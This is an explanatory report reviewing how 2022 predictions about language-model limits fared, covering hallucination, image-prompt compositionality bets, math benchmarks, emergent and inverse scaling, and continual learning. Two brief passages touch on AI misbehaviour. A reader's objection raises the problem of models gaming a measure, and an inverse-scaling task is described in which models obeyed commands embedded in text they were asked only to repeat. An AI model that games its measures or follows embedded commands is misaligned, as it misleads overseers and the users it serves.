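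The claim that hallucination cannot be fixed has held up better, if it means that general-purpose models will keep making some things up, as every leading model still does. The theory does not imply that this is permanent, since a model can abstain, and Gemini 4's rate of 4% shows that a large model can mostly avoid false answers when it does not know. But a model that abstains too often is less useful, and developers have not agreed on how much usefulness to give up for fewer false answers.

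Bender also predicted that the remaining errors would be more obscure and therefore harder for readers to notice. HalluHard supports this. With search, Opus 4.5 rarely cited a research paper that did not exist, but the papers it cited did not support almost a third of its claims. A reader would have to open the papers to find these errors.

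## How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

A forecaster can be right about when a limit will fall and wrong about what will remove it, or the reverse. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, estimated that grade-school math would take 10¹⁶ parameters. The estimate did not help predict the date, but they were right that increasing size alone would be a very slow way to reach that goal. Most people who argued about these limits in 2022 said much less about either question, so their forecasts are harder to score.

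### The bet on image prompts

In the spring of 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions. It usually drew the right objects but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut when the prompt asked for it on a fox. Researchers call the missing skill compositionality, the ability to combine parts in the way a description states. Scott Alexander wrote that "a slightly better language model would solve most" of these problems, probably within months. A commenter named Vitor answered that DALL-E 2 failed because it lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was probably "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence.

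They agreed on a bet, whose terms and history appear in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best image model of the day five prompts and generate ten pictures for each:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
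- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick, as a 3D render
- a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball, as pixel art

Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, one or more of the ten pictures got every detail right. These terms are lenient, because a model that gets each picture right only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture per prompt, which gives Alexander about a 77% chance of winning.

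| Date | Model | Prompts passed | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander alone |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with Gwern's agreement |

Alexander first declared victory in September 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He counted three passes for Imagen and took them as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough. Readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate AI output, asked ten of them to judge the pictures. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether a globe near the llama's tail was a bell, and none of them thought that the farmer looked like one. (Imagen refused to draw people, so robots stood in for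 them.)

Forecasters on the website Metaculus also expected a win too early. They gave a 90% chance that a model would win the bet during 2023 to the satisfaction of Surge's Edwin Chen, according to Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), but none did. Alexander's "a few months" was therefore too short, but his three-year forecast was right, since OpenAI released the winning image generator in March 2025, just over two months before the deadline.

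GPT-4o's image generator works differently from DALL-E 2, a diffusion model that starts from random noise and removes it little by little, guided by the description. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-4o safety report (2025) describes the new generator as part of ChatGPT's own model and as autoregressive, meaning that it produces a picture piece by piece, as a language model produces text. According to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), the company trained the model on images and text together, then applied "aggressive post-training". OpenAI reports that the model can keep track of 10 to 20 objects, compared with about 5 to 8 for other systems. A diagram in one of the sample pictures suggests that a diffusion step still turns the model's output into pixels.

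This is a new method by the definitions used here, since the training objective changed. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so outsiders cannot tell how much scale added. Alexander's first guess, a better language model, is closer to what happened than "simple scaling". Vitor was wrong if "AI-complete" meant that the five prompts required general intelligence. The terms of the bet did not cover the cause of the improvement, so it settled only the date. The bet also concerned image models, so it is evidence about the limits of language models only to the extent that both kinds of model failed because they lacked a world model, as Vitor believed.

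In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet but disputed the conclusion Alexander drew from it. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on pictures like them, and that passing a few prompts does not show mastery of the skill. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

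Training on the original prompts can't explain successes with new ones. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew another odd scene, a scientist at a nightclub balancing a red basketball on a blue frisbee. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten altered some of Marcus's 2022 examples, and ChatGPT drew those correctly too, including a horse riding a cowboy. But it made many errors with a left-handed writer whose watch should have shown 3:20. Alexander also found a failure when he combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline and a raven with a key. *Preliminary Explorations with GPT-4o(mni) Native Image Generation* (2025) likewise found that the model did well on general descriptions but had trouble with intricate combinations.

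The model's skill seems to generalize but fail as the number of conditions grows, much as o3's planning did with more constraints. Alexander spoke of mastery too soon, and Marcus's comparison to memorization doesn't fit the new prompts the model got right. Marcus's prediction that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 remains open.

### Marcus's six claims

In November 2023 Marcus listed what he had argued in his Nautilus essay. The list, from Marcus, in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, has six items, which have fared as follows:

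- Scale is not everything. This was right. Long arithmetic, planning and self-correction improved mainly through written steps, tools and reinforcement learning.
- There was no serious solution to compositionality. This was true in 2022. Models have since improved a great deal, and whether they have solved the problem depends on the standard.
- Hallucinations were not going away. This has been right so far, although the best models now make far fewer false statements.
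- Reliability would continue to be a problem. This was right too, but Marcus set no threshold at which it would stop being one.
- Misinformation and factual accuracy were unsolved and would probably stay so for some time. For factual accuracy, this was right on any ordinary reading.
- Large language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the field needed a new paradigm. This is unsettled, because people disagree about what AGI is and about whether a reasoning model is still a language model in the sense he meant.

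Three of the six forecasts are that a problem will persist. Such forecasts easily come true, since a system that errs once in a thousand questions is still too unreliable for some purposes. The title *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* suggested a riskier forecast, that progress was about to slow, but it did not slow, and GPT-4 arrived a year later. In early 2025 Marcus, in *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, counted GPT-4 as one more huge advance, said he had been agnostic about how many more there would be, and admitted that in the 2022 essay he had not anticipated how well OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, might work.

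Marcus also restated the thesis more narrowly in the comments on Alexander's victory post, writing that his main claim in 2022 was that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucinations and reasoning. This fairly summarizes one of the essay's arguments, and it has held up. The large gains in reasoning came from reinforcement learning, and scale has done little to make models admit ignorance.

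Evidence from single products is weaker, because a model can improve a lot and still invent facts. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, pointed out that xAI's Grok 3 used 15 times the compute of Grok 2 and still invented an earthquake in Montana.

### Whether tools and reasoning models are hybrids

The essay's remedy was to combine neural networks with explicit rules, an approach now called neurosymbolic AI. Marcus believes the field has since adopted it. He cites DeepSeek's R1, whose training used rules to check answers, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code leaked in 2026. His article *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes the agent's central component as a 3,167-line program with 486 branch points, the sort of IF-THEN logic that the founders of AI would have recognized. He concluded that Claude Code "isn't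 better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic. He also counts any model that runs computer code as a hybrid.

The case for tools is good. Calculators made language models reliable at long multiplication, and they follow the kind of rule that Marcus described in 2022. His *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites a planning study in which a hybrid system used almost a hundred times less energy than a language model, which agrees with Corrêa and colleagues' estimate for classical planners.

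R1 is a poor example because the rules that checked its answers were used only during training. Reasoning models have also solved problems without the symbolic parts that Marcus might have expected them to need. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, solved most of its disguised planning problems without tools.

The leaked Claude Code program shows how many rules Anthropic wrote, but not how much they contribute. Measuring that would require testing an older and a newer model, each with and without the surrounding program. Without those four scores, nobody can tell whether Claude Code's performance comes from the program or the model inside it. The program surely helps, since it lets the model run code and read the errors, but a 2022 language model could not have done the same job inside it.

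In February 2025 Marcus took the success of reasoning models as a win for his neuro-symbolic approach. A few months later, *A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presented his view that Apple's paper on the collapse of these models confirmed his older criticisms. The two positions are consistent if a neuro-symbolic hybrid is necessary but not sufficient, and he does say that it is only a starting point. But then neither result could easily have counted against him. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) calls the approach a "broad church". If it includes every language model that can call a program, almost everyone in AI now uses it.

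### De Freitas and LeCun

De Freitas's forecast, "It's all about scale now!", is hard to judge because he gave no date and used "scale" broadly. His accompanying list included smarter memory from new network designs. If everything on the list counts as scale, almost any improvement would have proved him right. He was wrong about planning, exact arithmetic and self-correction if scale means only more parameters, data and pretraining compute.

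He did make one testable claim, that large networks would learn to create and use symbols by themselves, without separate machinery for them. Much of this has come true. Models now keep track of states in formal planning notation, write proofs and carry partial results from one line to the next, using the same kind of network as GPT-3. They still use a program for long calculations when they can, so the claim holds better for reasoning than for exact computation.

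LeCun's record is mixed in a different way. In 2022 he ridiculed Marcus's essay on Facebook, writing that AI was "not 'hitting a wall'", but in the same month he was already listing reasoning and planning as missing concepts. He agreed with Marcus that something was lacking but objected to his diagnosis and remedy. Marcus therefore overstated the change when he later described LeCun as one of the first technology leaders to turn from cheerleader to sceptic.

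On the main question, whether size would be enough, his "necessary, but not sufficient" was a good forecast. His more specific forecasts did worse:

- He expected no text-trained model to learn what happens to an object on a pushed table. Models learned many such facts from text.
- He expected planning to require a new architecture with an explicit world model and a search for the lowest cost. An ordinary Transformer learned to plan through further training.
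- He later argued that errors in long answers would compound and that only a major redesign could help. Reasoning models now repair many of their errors.

He was mostly right to object that language models spent no extra computation on harder questions, something reasoning models now do. His broader forecast, that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, has no date and remains open.

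The best forecast of what would work came before the dispute, from OpenAI, the laboratory most identified with scale. In 2020, Brown and colleagues there proposed adding goals learned from people, reinforcement learning and images, which correspond roughly to instruction tuning, reasoning models and GPT-4o. They gave no dates either.

### The MATH forecasts and Minerva

Individuals in a public quarrel choose their own claims, which makes them poor subjects for scoring. Forecasting contests fix the questions and the deadline in advance. In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks in each of the next four years. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions that the group had put together itself. The best model then scored 6.9%. Steinhardt reported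 the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022):

- On MATH, the forecast for 30 June 2022 was 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%.
- On the exam benchmark MMLU, the forecast was 57.1%, and the result was about 68%.
- On a test of video understanding, progress was somewhat faster than forecast.
- On recognizing images that someone had altered to fool the model, progress was somewhat slower.

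The results on MATH and MMLU were in the far tail of the forecasters' probability distributions. The forecasters had not expected models to pass 50% on MATH until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that surprisingly fast. He also commissioned a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and its 75th percentile for 2026 was about the score models reached in 2022.

Google published the result on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the best published score was 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When a forecast is scored on a single date, one new result can turn a large overestimate into a large underestimate, so the 38-point miss is not a precise measure of anyone's skill.

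The model was Minerva. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, built it in three steps:

1. Start with PaLM, Google's general language model, in three sizes.
2. Continue next-token training on 38.5 billion tokens of scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Ordinary cleaning strips out much of the notation on such pages, and the researchers preserved it.
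3. Prompt the model to write out its steps, sample many solutions to each problem (256 for the smaller models, 64 for the largest) and submit the most common answer.

| PaLM parameters | PaLM alone | After technical training | With majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

Increasing size alone, from the smallest model to the largest, added 7.3 points. Adding the technical data and voting to the smallest model added 23.9 points. All the changes combined added 48.8 points, which leaves 17.6 for the interaction between size and the other two changes. The interaction is slightly negative when measured in log-odds, but the data and voting contribute more than size in either unit. The smallest Minerva with voting scored almost three times as high as the largest PaLM. The comparison is imperfect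 because the largest model received only 26 billion tokens of extra training, while the smallest received 164 billion.

Under this report's definitions, the selected data is engineering, because the training objective stayed the same, and majority voting is a new method. The 2021 forecasters would have needed to foresee both. Chain-of-thought prompting appeared in January 2022, months after their contest closed, and the voting technique came later.

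Minerva also managed mathematical reasoning with less than many had expected it to need. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) wrote in *Minerva* that many believed such reasoning would require new architectures, external tools or "a more profound paradigm shift". Minerva used the existing architecture and no calculator. Its reasoning ability was modest, and about half of the errors in a sample were miscalculations.

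### Larger tournaments

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 people to forecast a wide range of technologies and dangers. Some were specialists in a field, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong records on earlier questions. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

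| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY result (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result came in July 2025. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters by much more. Both groups overestimated progress on clean hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Across all the questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend.

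Forecasters' first estimates also lagged behind results that were already public. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt notes that in their first round, from about July 2022, superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above Minerva's recent score. He attributes this to their failure to foresee Minerva, and adds that some may have run out of time.

Later forecasts came closer. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, asked Metaculus forecasters for the best result by 2025. The crowd predicted 95%, and the result was 94.8%, but the question stayed open until the last day, which makes the match less impressive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives better evidence. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, the median forecast was 40%, and the result rose from 2% when the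 survey began to 40.7%. Forecasts were 20 points too low on cybersecurity tasks and 7 points too high on fixing software bugs.

Forecasters who were well calibrated one year were not necessarily so the next. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its writer's January forecast for the length of software tasks that AI could complete looked clearly too conservative by early March. Prominent optimists have instead forecast too much progress. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) recalls that in 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. In August 2026 he forecast AI that could do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

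For all these questions, forecasters predicted a number or an event by a date. A MATH score of 50.3% counts the same whether it comes from a bigger network, better data or taking the most common answer from 64 attempts. A forecaster who expected a giant model instead of Minerva would still have scored well on the MATH question.

Steinhardt is one of the few who graded his reasons as well as his forecasts. His forecast for MATH in mid-2023 was good, and the result, 69.6%, fell at his 41st percentile. He had named most of the causes in advance but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He roughly estimated that about 8 of the 18 points gained that year came from fine-tuning GPT-4 on its own step-by-step solutions, which its developers had intended only to tidy the format. He found that the gains on MMLU that year came primarily from scaling up, so the two benchmarks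 rose for different reasons, which nobody could tell from the scores.

A forecast would have to specify a model's size and training to test whether progress came from scale or from new methods. The forecast "PaLM with 540 billion parameters and no extra mathematical data will score under 10% on MATH" would have come true, and people in 2022 would have learned more about the dispute from it than from any forecast of the year's best score.

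### Scores by limit

The table covers the six disputed limits and the image bet. Where nobody gave a date, the fifth column scores the forecasts only on whether the limit would be overcome.

| Limit | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 | What removed or reduced it | Right about whether or when | Right about what |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | LeCun: text alone would never teach some physical facts | Leading models easily answer everyday questions | Mostly scale, then instruction tuning | Defenders of scale | Defenders of scale, for simple facts |
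| Context length | Long windows would need a replacement for attention | Windows of a million tokens, which models use unevenly | Engineering | People who expected ordinary engineering to be enough | The same people |
| Arithmetic | Larger models would learn exact sums; Marcus: they would need explicit rules | Reliable with tools; long sums without them can still go wrong | Calculators, code and written steps | Defenders of scale, with tools allowed | Marcus, about tools |
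| Planning | LeCun: needs a world model; Kambhampati's group: models retrieve plans | The best models rival classical planners at finding valid plans, with gaps | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | Defenders of scale | Critics, that size was not enough; Brown and colleagues, on the remedy |
| Self-verification | LeCun, from 2023: errors compound without a redesign | Much better, with mistakes that models still miss | Reinforcement learning and examples of correction | People who expected improvement | Brown and colleagues, on the remedy |
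| Hallucination | Altman and Suleyman, in 2023: mostly over by 2025; Marcus: not going away | Less frequent, still present in every leading model | More knowledge, search and training to abstain | Marcus | Marcus, that scale was not enough |
| Combining parts in pictures | Alexander: within three years; Vitor: "AI-complete" | Alexander won in June 2025; harder scenes still failed then | Image generation inside a language model; share of scale unknown | Alexander | Unsettled |

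People who expected progress were the best at predicting whether the limitations would be overcome, except for hallucination. Critics were better than defenders of scale at predicting how each limitation that involved several steps of reasoning would be overcome, though most critics proposed remedies that the field did not use.

### Hindsight, selection and shifting definitions

These verdicts are made in hindsight. Further training on mathematics and majority voting now look obvious, but when Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. A fair verdict depends on what a careful person could have known in 2022, when the evidence included flat scores on several of these skills.

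The choice of cases also biases the scores. The six limits were chosen because people argued about them, and people argue about failures that are vivid and in doubt. The list therefore omits failures that quietly disappeared in 2021 and ones that nobody had thought to test. Alexander wrote in 2025 that AI had so far managed, through better pattern-matching, everything that people had said would require "real understanding", but his sample consists of claims bold enough to remember. Marcus's list of six has the opposite bias, since he drew it up himself 20 months later. A list that both sides fix in advance avoids these biases, and Marcus agreed to one in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. The bet grew out of ten challenges that Marcus set at the end of 2024, and it runs to the end of 2027.

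Changes of definition are harder to guard against because each is reasonable on its own. De Freitas used "scale" to include new network designs. Marcus uses "neurosymbolic" to include a language model that calls a calculator. Kambhampati's group classified o1 as something other than a language model, so its results did not count against the claim that language models cannot plan.

In the 2022 survey, only 17% of language researchers expected scaled-up existing techniques to be enough. That result has the same weakness, because both sides can claim to have been right. Reinforcement learning, written reasoning steps and the Transformer all existed when the researchers answered, but combining them could count as a new idea.

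## Signs that separated the two kinds of limit

Someone who wanted to sort the disputed limits in 2022 could not wait for the results described above. Five kinds of evidence might have helped to tell a limit that size would remove from one that needed something else:

- Steady improvement with size at a fixed method. If scores rise with each larger model while the training and the prompt stay the same, a still larger model should do better again.
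- A flat or falling curve. Size does not seem to supply what the task requires.
- A sharp gain from changing only the prompt. The parameters are the same before and after, so the model already had the ability.
- A proof that something is impossible. A proof holds only under its premises, so the question is whether developers can drop one of them.
- An automatic check on answers. Developers can then pick out right answers or train a model on them.

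Reading a curve of scores against size turned out to be harder than the first two signs suggest.

### Curves that jump

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (June 2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of cases in which models scored at chance up to a certain size and well above chance beyond it. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from smaller models' scores cannot predict it.

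Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's design, which reads text in one direction, or its training objective, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later beat chance without either change. More scale was enough, even though GPT-3's flat scaling curve had looked like a reason to replace the design.

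The size at which an ability appeared in one family of models was a poor guide to the size needed in another. PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version beat chance on 14 tasks on which two larger models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, had not. The size at which a method began to help could also vary. One form of instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and helped only at around 100 billion, but other researchers soon got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

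*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring rule creates most of the jumps. When only a fully correct answer counts, errors compound as in LeCun's formula, so a model that gets each token right with probability *p* gets all *L* tokens right with probability *p*^*L*. Suppose five models of increasing size get each digit of a five-digit answer right 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the time. The average number of correct digits rises evenly from one to five, but the share of fully correct answers is 0.03%, 1%, 8%, 33% and 100%, which looks like a sudden leap.

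"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability came from the scoring method, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped when only exact answers counted, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly as models grew. With more test questions, even the small models scored slightly above chance on exact answers. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

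A smooth score can also mislead. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, one of the replacements that Schaeffer and colleagues used. This score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives the options and the correct values, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. On a test with four options, a model that is always certain of option A averages 1.5, and one that gives every option 25% averages 0.75. The second model's error is half as large, although both models are right a quarter of the time and neither has learned anything about the questions. Some jumps remained under continuous measures that avoid this fault. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the 2024 paper's conclusion that these abilities appear when the pretraining loss reaches a tipping point.

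In 2022, partial credit would have revealed progress that exact scoring hid, but it would not have shown that long sums were within reach. A model that gets 95% of digits right gets every digit of a 50-digit answer right only 8% of the time.

### Curves that fall

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest with a top prize of $100,000, asked for tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew 99 entries and gave 11 of them third prizes, according to McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*. No entry won a higher prize, in large part because none showed convincingly that the failure would do harm in practice. People agreed with the intended answers at least 98% of the time, so the tasks were not obscure. Three of the winners show what went wrong:

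- Asked for a quote that ends in "heavy" and begins "Absence makes the heart grow", larger models increasingly preferred "fonder".
- Asked what a beagle is not a type of, larger models increasingly chose "dog" over "pigeon".
- After ten examples in which good bets won money and bad bets lost it, larger models approved of a bad bet that happened to win.

The familiar quote appears in training text, and a model that predicts text better is more likely to repeat it. The other two failures probably have a different cause. A small model can't follow the question about the beagle, so it guesses. A medium-sized model has learned to match "beagle" with "dog", which is easier, and confidently does that instead. A larger model may also take the word "not" into account. A score far below chance on a two-option test is therefore a sign of learning, since a model that guessed at random would score about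 50%.

Wei, Kim and colleagues (November 2022, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*) ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest. As model size increased, accuracy still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. With a single solved example in the prompt, accuracy on those first four tasks stayed flat or turned upward. On a task about a simple logical inference, PaLM reached nearly 100% at every size when it wrote out its reasoning steps.

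McKenzie and colleagues were more cautious about the recovery. On four of the six tasks, the largest PaLM model still scored below the smallest. GPT-4 handled several of the tasks well but did worse than every GPT-3 model on the altered quotes. On a task that required repeating or capitalizing a text without obeying commands inside it, models improved up to about 10²¹ training operations and then got worse, as they became better at following instructions.

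Declines of this kind have not disappeared. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse than smaller ones on 3.9% to 11.3% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Some of these declines may be due to chance, since the problems were picked out because they showed one. Reasoning remedied many of the 2022 failures, but *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer.

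### Which signs misled

Here are the five signs for each disputed limit. Evidence that appeared after 2022 has its year beside it.

| Limit | Steady gain with size | Flat or falling curve | Sharp gain from prompt alone | Impossibility argument and weak premise | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | Yes, on most tests | Nearly flat on feelings and motives | Some, from rewording | LeCun's, not a proof: text must state each fact | Multiple choice only |
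| Context length | No | Flat, by developers' choice | No | Quadratic bound: a long text costs too much | Yes |
| Arithmetic | Yes, on short numbers | Near zero on long numbers | Yes, on word problems | Depth theorems (2023): the model answers directly | Yes |
| Planning | Hardly any | Near zero | No (2023) | None | Yes |
| Self-verification | Some, after training on critiques | Flat on explaining known flaws | No (2023) | Compounding errors (2023): errors are permanent | Mathematics and code |
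| Hallucination | Yes, for knowledge and calibration | Falling on TruthfulQA | Some, for calibration | Calibration bound (2023): the model stays calibrated | Short facts only |

Steady improvement with scale was a good sign that larger models would solve common sense, but a misleading one for arithmetic. GPT-3's success with two-digit sums suggested that longer ones would soon follow, but each extra digit required a much larger model. Steady improvement was also misleading for hallucination, because a model that knows more can still guess when it doesn't know the answer.

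Part of any such rise may also be unrelated to the skill being tested. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger nost (2021) pointed out that a prompted score reflects both how well a model guesses what the prompt's author wants and how well it does it. Larger models improve at both, but readers tend to credit the whole gain to the second. As evidence, nost cited BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, which matched it on most of the tasks in OpenAI's paper after training on examples of each task. Nost also criticized OpenAI's prompts for the word-meaning test, so that flat curve may have been partly a fault of the prompt. But nost also predicted that larger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it", which has not held up for models with further training.

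Flat scaling curves correctly indicated that size did little for disguised planning problems, but they did not show that language models could not plan. The flat curve for context length did not show how hard that limit was to overcome. The falling curve on TruthfulQA was also misleading. On the multiple-choice version, the largest Gopher model scored more than 20% above chance, although the smaller ones had stayed near chance.

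The most useful sign available in 2022 was an improvement from changing the prompt alone. Chain-of-thought results showed within months that existing models could solve multi-step problems, and later training built on that ability. A lack of improvement was much less informative, because a prompt can bring out only what a model already does fairly often. Writing out steps hardly helped GPT-4 in Blocksworld, and asking models to review their answers made the answers worse, yet reinforcement learning greatly improved both skills.

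All of the proofs were correct, but only the quadratic bound dates from 2022. People drew the wrong conclusion about context length from it because they added a premise about cost that it did not contain. The depth theorems were more helpful because they assumed that the model answers directly, which was what developers had to change.

Among the limits that needed a new method, the sign that best separated those that fell quickly from those that did not was whether answers could be checked automatically. Arithmetic and planning have exact checks, and both improved very fast once developers trained models on checkable answers. Hallucination has exact checks only for short factual questions, and it has been harder to reduce. This sign was visible in 2022, since programs that validate plans had existed long before then, but few people knew how much training on such checks would achieve. The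 sign was no help with common sense, which improved without automatic checks.

Six cases cannot establish any of this. Suppose each sign were a coin toss unrelated to the outcomes. A sign would agree with at least five of the six outcomes 7 times in 64, or 11% of the time, and at least one of five signs would do so 1 − (57/64)⁵, or 44%, of the time. The cases are also not independent, because reinforcement learning on checkable answers accounts for much of the progress on three of them. And people who already knew the outcomes chose the signs. Applying the signs to a new case before its outcome is known would be a fairer test.

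### Learning after training

Using a language model does not change its parameters, so the model carries no information from one conversation to the next unless someone supplies it again as text. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means making lasting improvements from experience after training.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for its importance in a June 2025 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner". The argument runs as follows:

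1. An employee gets better at a job over time and learns what the employer prefers.
2. A language model can do many of the same tasks but does not improve in this way. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite Patel's automatic transcripts, for example, but Patel still hired a person to do it.
3. More training data for each office task would not supply the missing ability.
4. If progress in AI stopped at that point, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear.

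Patel expected developers to release a broken version of continual learning before a good one. Patel thought a system that learned on the job and pooled the lessons of all its copies might become superintelligent quite rapidly. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel pointed to a tension in the optimists' position, since training models in advance on checkable tasks would be wasted effort if a humanlike learner were close.

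Others also thought the problem was deep. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and called this "a very fundamental thing". Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, had said a month earlier that AGI was still a decade away, though he thought the remaining problems were tractable.

There are two main approaches to continual learning. One leaves the parameters alone and gives the model saved memories, notes and a longer context window. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, replying to Patel in the newsletter Interconnects, agreed that language models without such features were "hopeless" at continual learning, but he expected the features to provide much of what Patel wanted once tools collected enough of a person's recent work. The other approach, test-time training, updates the parameters during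 use. Its main difficulty is that new training can overwrite old skills. Developers would also have to check a model that keeps changing.

In November 2026 Patel predicted superintelligence by 2030, after putting it at least the better part of a decade away earlier that year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) points to mathematics, where AI went in about three years from unreliable four-digit addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in the field, in 88 hours. Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics because developers can measure whether a change to a model works, so systems that automate this research could produce the advances that today's models lack.

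Patel came to expect that a fast search by machines, rather than a slow one by people, would overcome the limit, but did not claim that models had learned to learn. A follow-up eleven days later, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), described GPT-6 as a system that can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that defining a measure that a model cannot game is most of the work. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as the loss on unseen text or how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game.

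Forecasters still disagree by more than a decade. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, unless companies slow down. He expected weaknesses such as models' need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" soon afterward. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gave a 10–20% chance that better software alone would set off such an acceleration in AI progress within three years, and his median date for the automation of all work was 2040. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expected models to become superhuman engineers within a few years, which would make experiments much easier but leave models not "dramatically different in nature".

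The five signs are mixed for this limit. Making models larger has not made their parameters change during use, so scale alone looks like the wrong remedy, as it was for context length. But notes help models whose parameters stay the same, much as prompts did, which suggests that developers can get part of the benefit without a new kind of training. Patel's case rests on experience with current models and doesn't prove that the limit is permanent.

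A program can automatically measure how fast a system learns a new game or an unfamiliar codebase, but it cannot easily judge whether a model has learned one editor's taste. If the pattern from planning and hallucination holds, the first kind of learning will improve much sooner. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam in 2027. That would be evidence of continual learning only if the system mastered an unseen game after about as much practice as a person needs, and played better the next day because of that practice.
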